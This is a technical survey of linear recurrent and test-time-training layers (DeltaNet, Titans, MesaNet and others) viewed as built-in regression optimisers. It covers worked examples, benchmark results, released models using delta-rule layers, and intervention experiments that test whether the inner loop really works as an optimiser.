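DeltaNet, test-time training layers and the Mesa layer all have built-in optimisers. They start from the regression problem behind the hand-written constructions, with keys as inputs and values as targets. They differ in the loss, how much of the past it covers, the kind of model that serves as memory, and how fully the layer minimises the loss.

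### From one regression problem to a family of layers

In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues derive most modern linear recurrent layers from this problem. At every token the layer takes one gradient step on a loss for the latest pair, plus a penalty on large weights. Suppose the loss is the dot product of the value with what the memory returns, with a minus sign:

$$L_t(S)=-v_t^\top Sk_t+\frac{1-\gamma_t}{2\beta_t}\|S\|^2.$$

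A step of size $\beta_t$ then gives $S_t=\gamma_tS_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$, which is gated linear attention. The write strength $\beta_t$ and the forget factor $\gamma_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the layer usually computes both from the current token. When $\gamma_t<1$, the penalty gives this loss a minimum at a multiple of $v_tk_t^\top$, which stores only the latest pair. Fully minimising the loss would therefore erase all earlier pairs, so the design works only because the layer stops after one step.

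DeltaNet takes a gradient step on the squared error for the latest key-value pair, which adds $\beta_t(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top$ to the memory. Song and Chen (2026) calculate in *One Token, Many Lessons* that this step multiplies the error on that pair by $1-\beta_t\|k_t\|^2$. For a key of length 1, a write strength $\beta_t$ of 1 removes the error, 0.5 halves it, and 0 leaves the memory unchanged. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole memory by a forget factor $\gamma_t$ before making the correction. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate forget factor for each coordinate of the key, so it can keep some stored directions while others fade.

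The memory can be a small neural network $f_W$ instead of a matrix, as in the test-time training layers that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024. These layers update the weights $W$ by gradient descent as they read. Titans adds momentum, so each update carries over part of the previous one. The Mesa layer uses a linear memory, but it solves for the memory that best fits all the pairs so far instead of taking a step towards it.

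| Layer | Inner loss | Update at token *t* | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | $-v_t^\top Sk_t$ plus penalty | $S_t=\gamma_tS_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$ | $S_tq_t$ |
| DeltaNet | $\frac12\lVert v_t-Sk_t\rVert^2$ | $S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t r_t k_t^\top$, with error $r_t=v_t-S_{t-1}k_t$ | $S_tq_t$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | as DeltaNet, after forgetting | $\bar S_t=\gamma_tS_{t-1}$, $\;S_t=\bar S_t+\beta_t r_t k_t^\top$, with error $r_t=v_t-\bar S_tk_t$ | $S_tq_t$ |
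| KDA | as DeltaNet, after forgetting | as Gated DeltaNet, with $\bar S_t=S_{t-1}D_t$ and $D_t$ diagonal | $S_tq_t$ |
| Test-time training | $\ell_t(W)=\frac12\lVert f_W(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$ | $W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$ | $f_{W_t}(q_t)$ |
| Titans | $\ell_t(W)$, as above | $U_t=\mu U_{t-1}-\eta\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$, $\;W_t=W_{t-1}+U_t$ | $f_{W_t}(q_t)$ |
| Mesa layer | squared error on all pairs so far, plus penalty | $G_t=\gamma_tG_{t-1}+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$, $\;H_t=\gamma_tH_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tk_t^\top$ | $G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$ |

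The rows for test-time training and Titans show the basic rule for one token at a time, but in practice these layers compute gradients for a batch of tokens at once.

Some designs don't match any single row of the table. Longhorn minimises a quadratic loss instead of taking a gradient step on it, but the loss covers only the latest pair. The result is a variant of DeltaNet. Atlas fits a sliding window of recent pairs and also allows a nonlinear memory.

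The same update rule can be derived from a different loss than the one in the second column. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives both linear attention and DeltaNet from squared error. The gradients of that loss give the delta rule when each is evaluated at the current memory, and linear attention when all are evaluated at a starting memory of zero.

### Two overlapping keys

A small example shows how the update rules differ. Let the first key be (1, 0) with value 1, and the second (0.6, 0.8) with value 0. Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The memory is a row of two numbers, both initially zero, and it does not decay.

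Linear attention adds 1 × (1, 0) for the first pair and nothing for the second, because its value is 0. The memory is then (1, 0), which returns 0.6 instead of 0 for the second key, (0.6, 0.8). The delta rule with step size 1 also stores (1, 0) after the first pair. This memory returns 0.6 for the second key, so the error is −0.6 and the update adds −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48). The new memory, (0.64, −0.48), correctly returns 0 for the second key, but it returns 0.64 instead of 1 for the first. Least squares without a penalty gives (1, −0.75), which fits both pairs. The first entry must be 1 for the first key to return 1, and the second entry, *w*, must then satisfy 0.6 + 0.8*w* = 0.

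| Rule | Memory | First key (target 1) | Second key (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Delta rule, one pass | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Delta rule, two passes | (0.87, −0.65) | 0.87 | 0 |
| Least squares | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

If the same two pairs arrive again, the delta rule's error on the first key falls from 0.36 to 0.13. Each further pass multiplies the error by 0.36, the square of the dot product, so the memory approaches the least-squares solution. According to von Oswald and colleagues, the Mesa layer can store a new association in one step, whereas DeltaNet generally needs the association to be presented several times.

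Whether 0.6 is a mistake depends on what the layer is for. If the second key had never occurred, 0.6 would be a reasonable guess based on a similar key. It is wrong here because the text supplied a different value, which linear attention could not take into account.

### Small networks as memory

A neural network can represent relations that no single matrix can, so one would expect it to make a better memory. The difficulty is training speed. Graphics processors are fast when they can handle many tokens at once, and DeltaNet allows this. Written out, its update is

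$$S_t=S_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top,$$

a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. A string of such updates collapses into one multiplication and one addition, so the layer can process a chunk of tokens together and still get exactly the result of correcting the memory token by token. A gradient step in a nonlinear network depends on the weights in a more complicated way, and the steps do not combine. Designers therefore compute all the gradients in a batch at the weights the memory had when the batch began. LaCT, a test-time training design, uses large chunks for this reason, 512 tokens in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

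Li and colleagues trained language models of about 0.5 billion parameters on 92.5 billion tokens. They compared the usual LaCT, whose gradients take earlier chunks into account, with a version that evaluates every gradient at the starting weights and so cannot correct its own errors. On three tests of finding one planted item in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the second version averaged 37.87% and the usual LaCT 28.25%.

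The average is weaker evidence against inner learning in nonlinear memories than it appears, because the self-correcting version scored lower only on the easiest test, with 44.85% against 90.85%. It did better on the other two, with 28.10% against 15.80% and 11.80% against 6.95%.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network is hard to fit in a single pass. They fitted two memories, one linear and one a two-layer network, to keys and values from a trained softmax model. After one pass, the linear memory could have the lower error. By the sixteenth pass, the network had the lower error when it learned from small chunks. A layer that reads a text once gets only one pass, so much of the network's extra capacity goes unused.

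Their own design, DeltaTTT, keeps two layers of memory but trains each with its own delta rule. The memory consists of matrices $A$ and $B$ with a nonlinear function $\phi$ between them. At each token, the default version first computes the error of each matrix, $a_t$ and $b_t$:

$$a_t=v_t-A_{t-1}k_t,\qquad h_t=\phi(A_{t-1}k_t),\qquad b_t=v_t-B_{t-1}h_t.$$

It then corrects both matrices, with write strengths $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, and reads the memory:

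$$A_t=A_{t-1}+\alpha_t a_t k_t^\top,\qquad B_t=B_{t-1}+\beta_t b_t h_t^\top,\qquad o_t=B_t\,\phi(A_tq_t).$$

$A$ learns to predict the value directly from the key. $B$ learns to predict the same value from $A$'s transformed output, so it may correct $A$'s errors. Each update is linear in its own matrix, so the fast chunked computation still works. But together the updates no longer follow the gradient of the memory's reconstruction error, because $A$'s update doesn't depend on what $B$ does with $A$'s output.

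In the LaCT architecture, DeltaTTT scored 50.47% on the retrieval tests, higher than both versions of LaCT. A transformer with full softmax attention scored 72.42%, but DeltaTTT's training throughput was 37% higher. When Li and colleagues stopped $B$ from learning during the sequence, DeltaTTT's score fell to 36.02%.

The surrounding network mattered as much as the learning rule. Plain DeltaNet scored 44.38% in its own architecture and 25.00% in LaCT's. Learning the memory's starting values during training, instead of setting them to zero, raised the score in LaCT's architecture to 40.52%. Von Oswald and colleagues had also found learned starting weights in their small trained networks. In DeltaNet's architecture, DeltaTTT scored 48.78% and Gated DeltaNet 47.60%, which is weak evidence for a better optimiser given how much these other design choices changed the scores.

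### The Mesa layer of 2023

The Mesa layer was first designed to test a hypothesis about ordinary transformers. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that trained transformers approach a least-squares solution over many layers. If they do, a layer that computes the solution directly should improve them.

The 2023 version uses recursive least squares, an old method for updating a regression as data arrive. Each new key changes the matrix in only one direction, so the Sherman–Morrison identity gives the new inverse from the old one with a few multiplications. This takes much less computation than inverting the matrix afresh at every token. Akyürek and colleagues also used this identity in their construction. The memory stays the same size however long the text is. Training also sets the strength of the penalty separately for each attention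 head.

Two drawbacks kept this version out of large models. Each inverse depends nonlinearly on the previous one, so the layer must process tokens one at a time, in training as well as in use. The layer also cannot forget safely, because the recursion combines the penalty and the data in a single matrix, and a forget factor shrinks both. With a factor of 0.95 per token, less than 1% of the penalty remains after 100 tokens. In directions where few recent keys point, the inverse can then grow very large, and the arithmetic becomes unstable.

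At 400 million parameters, the original layer trained about ten times more slowly than the later version. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was about 3.2 points (23%) higher. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to the lack of forgetting.

### MesaNet: two running sums and a solver

*MesaNet* keeps the regression problem but changes how the layer solves it. The layer stores two matrices, $G_t$ and $H_t$, and updates each by scaling down the old matrix and adding a new term, as in gated linear attention. $G_t$ sums values times keys. $H_t$ sums keys times keys, so it records how the stored keys overlap. The layer adds the penalty matrix $\Lambda$ only when it reads the memory, so forgetting doesn't weaken the penalty. Together, the two sums contain everything needed to minimise the squared error over the whole past, so the layer can discard the tokens. Storing $H_t$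 adds less than 1% to the model's total memory.

To read the memory, the layer solves $(H_t+\Lambda)\,q_t^*=q_t$ for a corrected query $q_t^*$ and returns $G_tq_t^*$. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution step by step and chooses each direction so that it does not undo the progress made along earlier ones. For the two pairs above, without a penalty,

$$G=(1,\;0),\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

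Suppose the query is the second key and the solver starts from the query itself. With no solver steps, the layer is plain linear attention and returns 0.6. After one step, it returns about 0.16. After two, the solver reaches the exact solution, $q^*=(0,\;1.25)$, and the layer returns 0.

The method also makes parallel training possible. Most of the computation in a solver step is multiplying $H_t$ by the current search direction $p$, which means computing $\sum_i k_i(k_i^\top p)$ with the appropriate fading. That sum is linear attention with keys in place of values and $p$ in place of the query. Fast code for linear attention already handles every position in a chunk at once, so MesaNet calls it repeatedly. MesaNet runs its solver steps inside a single layer, whereas the 2023 construction spread such steps over successive layers.

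With *k* solver steps, a Mesa layer needs roughly *k* times as many arithmetic operations as gated linear attention, and the main experiments used 30 steps. But generating text involves more time fetching data from memory than doing arithmetic, and von Oswald and colleagues measured sampling speeds competitive with those of other linear layers. The solver can also stop early on easy problems, so the amount of computation varies with the text.

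### One-billion-parameter language models

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The models had the same architecture except for the layer that mixes information between tokens, and they were trained on the same data in the same order. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each model. This makes the comparison an unusually clean test of whether a better inner optimiser makes a better language model.

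On held-out text, MesaNet had the lowest perplexity in the family (10.83), only slightly below Gated DeltaNet (10.89) and DeltaNet (11.01). The benchmark scores vary more. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained softmax models that can attend only to the last 4 or 1,024 tokens, to find out how much long-range memory each benchmark needs.

| Model | Global reasoning | Local reasoning | In-context recall | Word scrambling |
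|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 44.34 | 51.44 | 39.64 | 7.29 |
| DeltaNet | 43.86 | 51.58 | 40.46 | 7.93 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.84 | 50.76 | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 45.03 | 50.49 | 41.79 | 10.10 |
| Softmax, last 4 tokens | 31.20 | 49.62 | 11.87 | 1.66 |
| Softmax, last 1,024 tokens | 45.68 | 51.35 | 40.84 | 6.66 |
| Full transformer | 45.54 | 51.62 | 52.27 | 6.98 |

On the global reasoning benchmark, MesaNet scores within about half a point of the transformer. A softmax model limited to 1,024 tokens scores slightly higher than both, so the benchmark does not require much long-range memory. The local reasoning tests require almost none, since a model that can look back only four tokens scores two points below the transformer. Earlier papers on recurrent layers often reported their results on benchmarks like these.

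In-context recall depends much more on memory, because the model has to retrieve facts from its context. MesaNet scores 41.79 and the transformer 52.27. Replacing DeltaNet's single correction with an exact solution gains 1.3 points but still leaves MesaNet 10.5 points behind the transformer. More solver steps cannot close this gap, because the Mesa layer already has the linear memory with the lowest squared error for the keys and values it receives. Limited capacity probably explains part of the gap. With keys of 128 entries, a head can store at most 128 unrelated pairs without error, while a transformer keeps the keys and values for every token in texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

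The word-scrambling tests come closest to in-context learning from worked examples. The prompt contains 100 scrambled words with their solutions, followed by a new scrambled word to solve. MesaNet scored 10.10% and the transformer 6.98%, but the transformer did better at translation from 50 examples. Both scrambling scores are low, so the result supports the inner-learning account only weakly.

Most of the recurrent models predicted the first 64 tokens of a text better than the transformer did, and MesaNet stayed ahead past token 512. A regression that learns well from few examples can't explain why recurrent models have this early advantage, because the best model over the first 64 tokens was Hawk, whose memory is a simple vector instead of a map from keys to values. Hawk deteriorated sharply after that, so the regression could still explain why MesaNet's advantage lasts.

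On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, far beyond the training length, MesaNet and Gated DeltaNet had similar perplexity, while the transformer's and DeltaNet's rose catastrophically. The softmax model with a 1,024-token window again did about as well as MesaNet, which suggests that a model can achieve good perplexity on long texts while making little use of distant tokens.

### What engineers choose and what training chooses

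Engineers choose the loss and the update rule of these layers, while training determines the keys and values, which define the regression problem. Von Oswald and colleagues make the same distinction in *MesaNet*, where they say that the model learns its inner objectives, but not its optimisers, from next-token prediction.

Depending on the slow weights that training produces, the inner optimiser may learn something useful or nothing at all. If $W_V$ is zero, every target is zero and a memory that starts at zero has nothing to learn. If the values are a fixed linear function of the keys, the layer relearns the same matrix in every text, which gives the model no new information. The gates can also make the layer skip a token, with a write strength near zero, or wipe its memory, with a forget factor near zero. Because the inner optimiser runs in all these cases, it takes an intervention to find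 out whether it is learning anything useful.

Training rewards a low inner loss only when it helps the model predict the next token. The gradient of the next-token loss passes back through the inner updates, so it shapes the keys, values and gates to improve the final prediction. If a less accurate memory predicts text better, training will favour it. So the mesa-objective, if a built-in optimiser can have one in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, is partly set by the engineer's formula and partly learned in training.

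The heads of a trained MesaNet solve quite different inner problems. Von Oswald and colleagues measured the condition number of $H_t+\Lambda$, which indicates how hard the system is to solve. In almost every layer, it was large and kept growing through the text in one or two heads, and stayed low and fairly constant in the rest. The heads that needed more solver steps often had forget factors close to 1 whatever the input, so they accumulated pairs over the entire text. A head with a factor of 0.9, by contrast, fits roughly the last ten tokens. Heads with the same equations can thus learn to act as long-term or short-term stores.

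Song and Chen studied how a network builds the pairs. Delta-rule layers usually pass keys, values and queries through a short convolution, which blends each with those of the three preceding tokens in fixed proportions. This blending provides the token binding that the weight constructions needed. Fixed proportions work poorly when the relevant word can appear at different distances. In "Alice thanked Bob" and "Alice warmly thanked Bob", the subject is two places before "Bob" in the first sentence and three places before it in the second.

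Song and Chen replaced the convolution with softmax attention over the same four-token window and left the update rule unchanged. In a KDA model with 340 million parameters, the key branch put most weight on the current token in 62% of windows and on the previous token in 32%. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the same token could dominate several pairs in a row. Successive pairs became more alike in every layer they measured. In the last layer, the average distance between neighbouring pairs fell from 1.237 to 0.689, where 0 means identical.

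Several delta-rule steps on nearly identical successive pairs amount to several gradient steps on one example. The delta rule lacked this repetition in the two-key example. The modified models also outperformed the originals on multiple benchmarks. Engineers don't fully determine how many steps a layer effectively takes on an association, because a network can learn to present the same pair repeatedly.

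### Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the regression view to training itself. It describes a model and its training procedure as optimisation problems at several levels, each with its own data and update rate. Layers such as DeltaNet fit a memory to tokens at a fast level, while pre-training fits the slow weights to the whole training set at a slower one. The paper therefore calls pre-training a form of in-context learning with a very long context. According to the paper, a standard transformer has only the two extremes of update rate, with attention responding to every token and feed-forward layers fixed after training.

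They also treat the optimisers used in training as memories. Momentum, the simplest example, keeps a running sum of gradients, $m_t=\mu m_{t-1}+g_t$. This is the gated linear attention update with gradients as values and a key that always equals 1. In this view, Adam is also a memory that compresses gradients by solving a regression.

This framework is useful for design because it motivates adding components that update at intermediate rates. Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope by combining such a memory with a version of Titans that learns its own update rule, and they report promising results in language modelling, continual learning and reasoning over long texts. The framework is much weaker as evidence about inner optimisers, because almost every recurrent network contains a learner if a running average counts as one.

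In DeltaNet, engineers fix the update rule and only its inputs are learned. A Hope layer also learns how to modify itself, so training determines part of the rule, and the layer's equations are less informative about which algorithm it ends up running.

### Delta-rule layers in released models

By late 2026, delta-rule layers were part of some of the largest models with public weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its launch post describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, built on Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 KDA layers and 24 layers of a compressed form of softmax attention, so about three quarters of the attention layers apply a delta rule. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same counts from the released configuration file.

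Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from the year before. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it has the same delta-rule layers.

Alibaba's Qwen models use Gated DeltaNet, starting with the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, judged that model not particularly competitive because it did worse than the smaller Qwen3 32B. But it had trained on fewer than half as many tokens as Qwen3 32B, so the comparison is weak evidence about the layer. Qwen then scaled the approach up to 397 billion parameters in Qwen3.5. A smaller version of Qwen3.5 has 40 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one softmax attention layer,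 according to its official model card, reproduced in the Korean review *Qwen3.5 아키텍처 종합 리뷰*.

AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B uses the same three-to-one ratio with KDA. Its technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), explains the choice with a direct comparison in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, where replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The two layers correct the memory in the same way and differ only in how they forget, so the gain came from finer control over forgetting, not from a stronger inner optimiser.

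None of these models uses a Mesa layer or a small network as memory. The developers chose the error-correcting rule that takes the least compute, mainly for efficiency. In Kimi K3, only the 24 softmax layers store something for every token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* puts this storage at 22.9 GiB for a million tokens, about a thirteenth of what the older Llama 3.1 70B would need. The softmax layers also let the model look up an earlier token directly, without using the delta-rule memory.

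## Intervention tests: whether a built-in inner loop works as an optimiser

A test-time training layer takes gradient steps on its inner loss by design, but the network around it may not depend on how well those steps fit keys to values. Researchers can test this by changing the inner loop and measuring how the network's predictions change. If the layer works by storing key-value pairs and looking them up, the predictions should improve or worsen with the fit.

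Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, found neither effect in the two designs they tested. They tested LaCT in a 760-million-parameter language model and in a smaller model that renders a scene from a new viewpoint. The other design, ViTTT, is an image classifier.

### Changing the inner loop of LaCT and ViTTT

Liu and colleagues first gave trained LaCT models extra inner gradient steps at inference, without changing the trained parameters. The inner loss fell, but both language modelling and view synthesis got steadily worse as the number of steps grew.

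They then reversed the sign of the inner gradients, so that the layer performed gradient ascent on its inner loss instead of descent. They retrained these models from scratch so the other parameters could adapt. In another experiment, they read the memory with the current token's key instead of its query. Neither change hurt performance much.

| | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis, PSNR in dB (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
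|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Liu and colleagues plotted the keys and queries of a trained view-synthesis model and found that they occupied different regions. The memory is thus fitted on keys but read with queries that differ from them. Liu and colleagues conclude that these memory layers do not store and retrieve associations.

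The results for queries are weak evidence for that conclusion. In the hand-written construction of gradient descent in linear attention, keys and queries come from the same matrix, and the layer still runs a regression on the prompt. Reading a memory with the current key predicts the current value based on similar earlier keys, which can be useful. The plot also used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can make modest differences look like separate clusters.

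### The reduction to linear attention

Liu and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. Suppose the memory is a network $f(x)=W\phi(x)$, where $W$ is a final linear layer without a bias and $\phi$ stands for all the layers before it. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the inner loss $\ell_t$ adds $g_t\,\phi_t(k_t)^\top$ to $W$, where

$$g_t=-\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial f_t(k_t)}.$$

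After $t$ tokens, the layer's output is therefore

$$o_t=\Big(W_1+\sum_{i=1}^{t}g_i\,\phi_i(k_i)^\top\Big)\,\phi_{t+1}(q_t).$$

Here $W_1$ is the starting value of the final layer, and $\phi$ has a subscript because the earlier layers may also change from token to token. The formula has the form of linear attention, with $\phi_i(k_i)$ as keys, $g_i$ as values and $\phi_{t+1}(q_t)$ as the query. Adding momentum to the inner optimiser only multiplies each $g_i$ by a number.

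The theorem holds for any differentiable inner loss if the final layer is linear and has no bias. This generality limits what one can conclude from it. Under squared error, $g_t$ equals $\eta(v_t-f_t(k_t))$, which is the memory's current error scaled by $\eta$. DeltaNet therefore also satisfies the theorem, although it corrects its errors at every token. If the earlier layers change too, the effective keys and queries depend on all the preceding text, unlike those in ordinary linear attention.

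Plain linear attention can run a step of gradient descent on a regression problem, and small trained networks have learned to use it that way. So a layer that reduces to linear attention could still contain an inner learner, although the more elaborate inner loop may be unnecessary.

Liu and colleagues removed the elaborate parts one after another to measure how much they contribute. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

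| Change | Perplexity | PSNR (dB) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Update only the final layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| Remove weight normalisation | 16.31 | 25.93 | 79.63% |
| Replace the network with one matrix | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| Remove per-token step sizes | 16.12 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| Remove orthogonalisation | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

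ViTTT lacks some of these parts, so its accuracy stays the same in several rows. Its last row removes a simpler normalisation of the gradient. The final version is standard linear attention with a learned starting memory. In the language model, this version's perplexity is 0.37 higher than the original's and 0.87 higher than the best variant's. View synthesis gets about 0.2 dB worse, and image classification improves slightly.

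The best variant updates only the final layer, so letting the whole inner network learn during the sequence brought no benefit in any of the three tasks. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that nonlinear memories are hard to fit in one pass. Freezing the earlier layers and removing weight normalisation also made it possible to process a whole sequence in parallel, which raised inference throughput by up to four times.

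Removing orthogonalisation, which evens out the strength of an update in different directions before the layer applies it, hurt the language model most. The reduction to linear attention is also least exact at this step. For LaCT with momentum, the derivation moves orthogonalisation inside a sum over past updates, which is valid only for linear operations, and orthogonalisation is not linear. Ordinary linear attention therefore does not reproduce the part of LaCT's optimiser that contributed most to the language model.

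### What gradient ascent tests

The ascent experiment is weaker evidence against the optimiser account than it looks, even though it trains the memory to do the opposite of its stated task. LaCT and ViTTT both use the dot-product loss, $-v^\top f(k)$, so reversing the sign of $v$ reverses the sign of the loss and its gradients. Ascent with values $v$ therefore produces exactly the same memory as descent with values $-v$. If a linear map computes the values, retraining only has to replace $W_V$ with $-W_V$ for the network to compute the same function as before. Liu and colleagues themselves explain the result by this kind of sign change.

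Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proved a related symmetry that leaves the values unchanged. It flips the signs of the starting weights of the memory's final layer and of the projection that reads its output. Under ascent, the final layer then goes through the same states as under descent but with the opposite sign, while the earlier layers' states and the outputs are the same as under descent. The proof requires that the final layer have no bias and that any further processing of the gradients preserve the symmetry. Hu also inspected the code for ViTTT and found that its ascent setting reverses the updates for only one of the memory's two components, so the other, a small convolution, still uses descent.

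Equal performance after retraining is therefore to be expected whether or not the layer works as a memory. If the starting weights are also drawn symmetrically around zero, neither sign has an advantage, and any difference between the two models is due to chance. The gap between 16.43 and 16.19 would then suggest that perplexity varies by a few tenths of a point between training runs. Several differences in the table of removed parts are no larger than that.

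The experiment does support the narrower claim that, under a dot-product loss, the direction of the inner optimisation has no meaning of its own, because which sign counts as storing a value depends on the rest of the network. Describing such a layer as descending a loss adds little to saying that it sums products of values and keys.

Under squared error, a change of sign is not enough. Take a matrix memory $S$ and reverse the values to compensate for ascent. The update is then

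$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\eta\,v_tk_t^\top+\eta\,S_{t-1}k_tk_t^\top,$$

whereas descent has a minus sign before the last term. Descent multiplies what the memory already returns for the key by $1-\eta\|k_t\|^2$ before adding the new value, and ascent multiplies it by $1+\eta\|k_t\|^2$. Suppose a layer stores the value 1 three times under the same key of length 1, with a step size of 0.5. Under descent, the memory returns 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching the correct value. Under ascent with reversed values, it returns 0.5, 1.25 and 2.375, and keeps growing. Linear attention lies in between, with 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

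Hu trained a small classifier from scratch under plain squared error, using either descent or ascent in the inner loop. Each task had eight new classes, 12 labelled examples and one query. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The direction mattered here, but the ascent model still learned most of the task. With so few examples per class, the growth had little time to build up, so longer sequences would be a harder test. The experiment did not test whether large language models with squared-error layers would show a similar gap.

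Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans and Atlas. Their theorem covers both designs, but the ascent result may not carry over because both designs use squared error.

### Solver steps in MesaNet

Results from MesaNet seem to contradict the finding that better inner optimisation makes predictions worse. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with 30 solver steps in every Mesa layer, then reduced the number of steps at inference. The loss on text rose, especially for tokens late in the sequence.

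The increase at late tokens is to be expected, because the regression problems in heads that hardly forget get harder to solve as the text grows, so a fixed cut in steps leaves the biggest errors in those heads late in the text.

It worked much better to use a stopping rule that ended each solve once the remaining error had fallen to one ten-thousandth of its starting size. The model performed as well as it did with 30 steps, using only about 9 on average. Looser stopping rules raised the loss evenly across the sequence instead of mainly at the end.

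The stopping rule reduces the number of steps while keeping the solutions accurate. If the network needed as many steps as in training, cutting them from 30 to about 9 should have raised the loss. The loss did not rise, because the solutions were still accurate. The trained network therefore depends on the solutions to its inner regression problems, which is stronger evidence for a working optimiser than the layer's equations alone.

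A language model may not need such accurate answers. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained models of about 400 million parameters with fewer solver steps from the start. The loss rose only slightly, and evenly across the sequence, until they used fewer than 10 steps. At 5 steps the increase was substantial. These results may overstate how many steps a model needs, because the layer's training method assumes that the solver has converged. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that a model trained with a varying number of steps could perform better with few steps.

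With no solver steps, the Mesa layer is gated linear attention. A one-billion-parameter model trained with gated linear attention reached a perplexity of 10.99. Solving the regression therefore improves perplexity by only about 1.5% when each model is trained with its own layer, although the difference on word scrambling is larger.

Measurements inside a 400-million-parameter MesaNet help explain why the overall gain is small. The heads that need the most solver steps usually produce outputs pointing in nearly the same direction as those of linear attention without a solver. The layer rescales each head's output to a standard size, so later layers receive mainly its direction. Much of the solver's computation therefore goes to heads where it changes the output relatively little.

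### Why more steps help one model and hurt the other

Training fixed the number of inner steps in both LaCT and MesaNet, and the other parameters adapted to the resulting outputs. Adding steps to LaCT or removing them from MesaNet changes those outputs without giving the network a chance to adapt. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the damage in LaCT to a mismatch between training and inference. But such a mismatch could also occur in a layer that works as a memory, so the test cannot show that LaCT would gain nothing from more steps if it trained with them.

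Extra steps also have different effects under the two losses. The Mesa layer's regularised squared error has a single minimum, so extra solver steps converge to one answer. A dot-product loss without a penalty has no minimum. For a matrix memory, two steps on the same key-value pair add $\eta vk^\top$ twice, which is the same as doubling the step size. If the correct value is 1, a memory that returns 2 has a lower dot-product loss than one that returns 1, although its answer is worse. LaCT's nonlinear memory and weight normalisation complicate this effect, but a falling inner loss still does not mean that the memory recalls values more accurately.

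A fairer comparison would train separate models with different numbers of inner steps on the same loss. MesaNet comes close to this, and its results suggest that a more accurate inner optimisation helps up to a point and then makes no further difference. The LaCT experiments did not include models trained with more inner steps.

### Error correction in trained language models

Layers that use the delta rule allow a more specific test, because researchers can remove the error correction and keep the rest of the update. In von Oswald and colleagues' comparison, Gated DeltaNet differs from gated linear attention only in having this correction. Adding it lowered perplexity by about 1% and helped with word scrambling, but hardly changed recall from the context.

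Li and colleagues measured how well such layers optimise their own inner objectives. On a text of 32,000 tokens, DeltaNet's updates reduced the memory's squared error over the whole sequence by 71% from its starting value. The reduction was 76% with a learned starting memory and 82% for DeltaTTT, so the inner optimisers do fit their data. The three designs rank in the same order on retrieval in LaCT's architecture, but each model produces its own keys and values, so the percentages refer to different regression problems.

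Hu removed error correction from two released language models, TTT-Linear with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, without retraining them. These models use squared error, but they first normalise the memory's prediction. At the start of training, normalisation gives nearly every prediction the same length. For a normalised prediction $\hat z$ of fixed length and a target $u$,

$$\tfrac12\|\hat z-u\|^2=\text{constant}-u^\top\hat z,$$

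so the squared error initially behaves like a dot-product loss on the normalised prediction. The part of the gradient that comes directly from the prediction almost vanishes. During training, the model learns different scaling factors for different coordinates, which brings this part back. In the trained TTT-Linear models, its size averaged about a quarter of that of the whole gradient.

Hu deleted this part and scored about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. The table also includes a control that restores each token's gradient to its original size after the deletion.

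| Inner update | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction removed, size restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| No updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Sign reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

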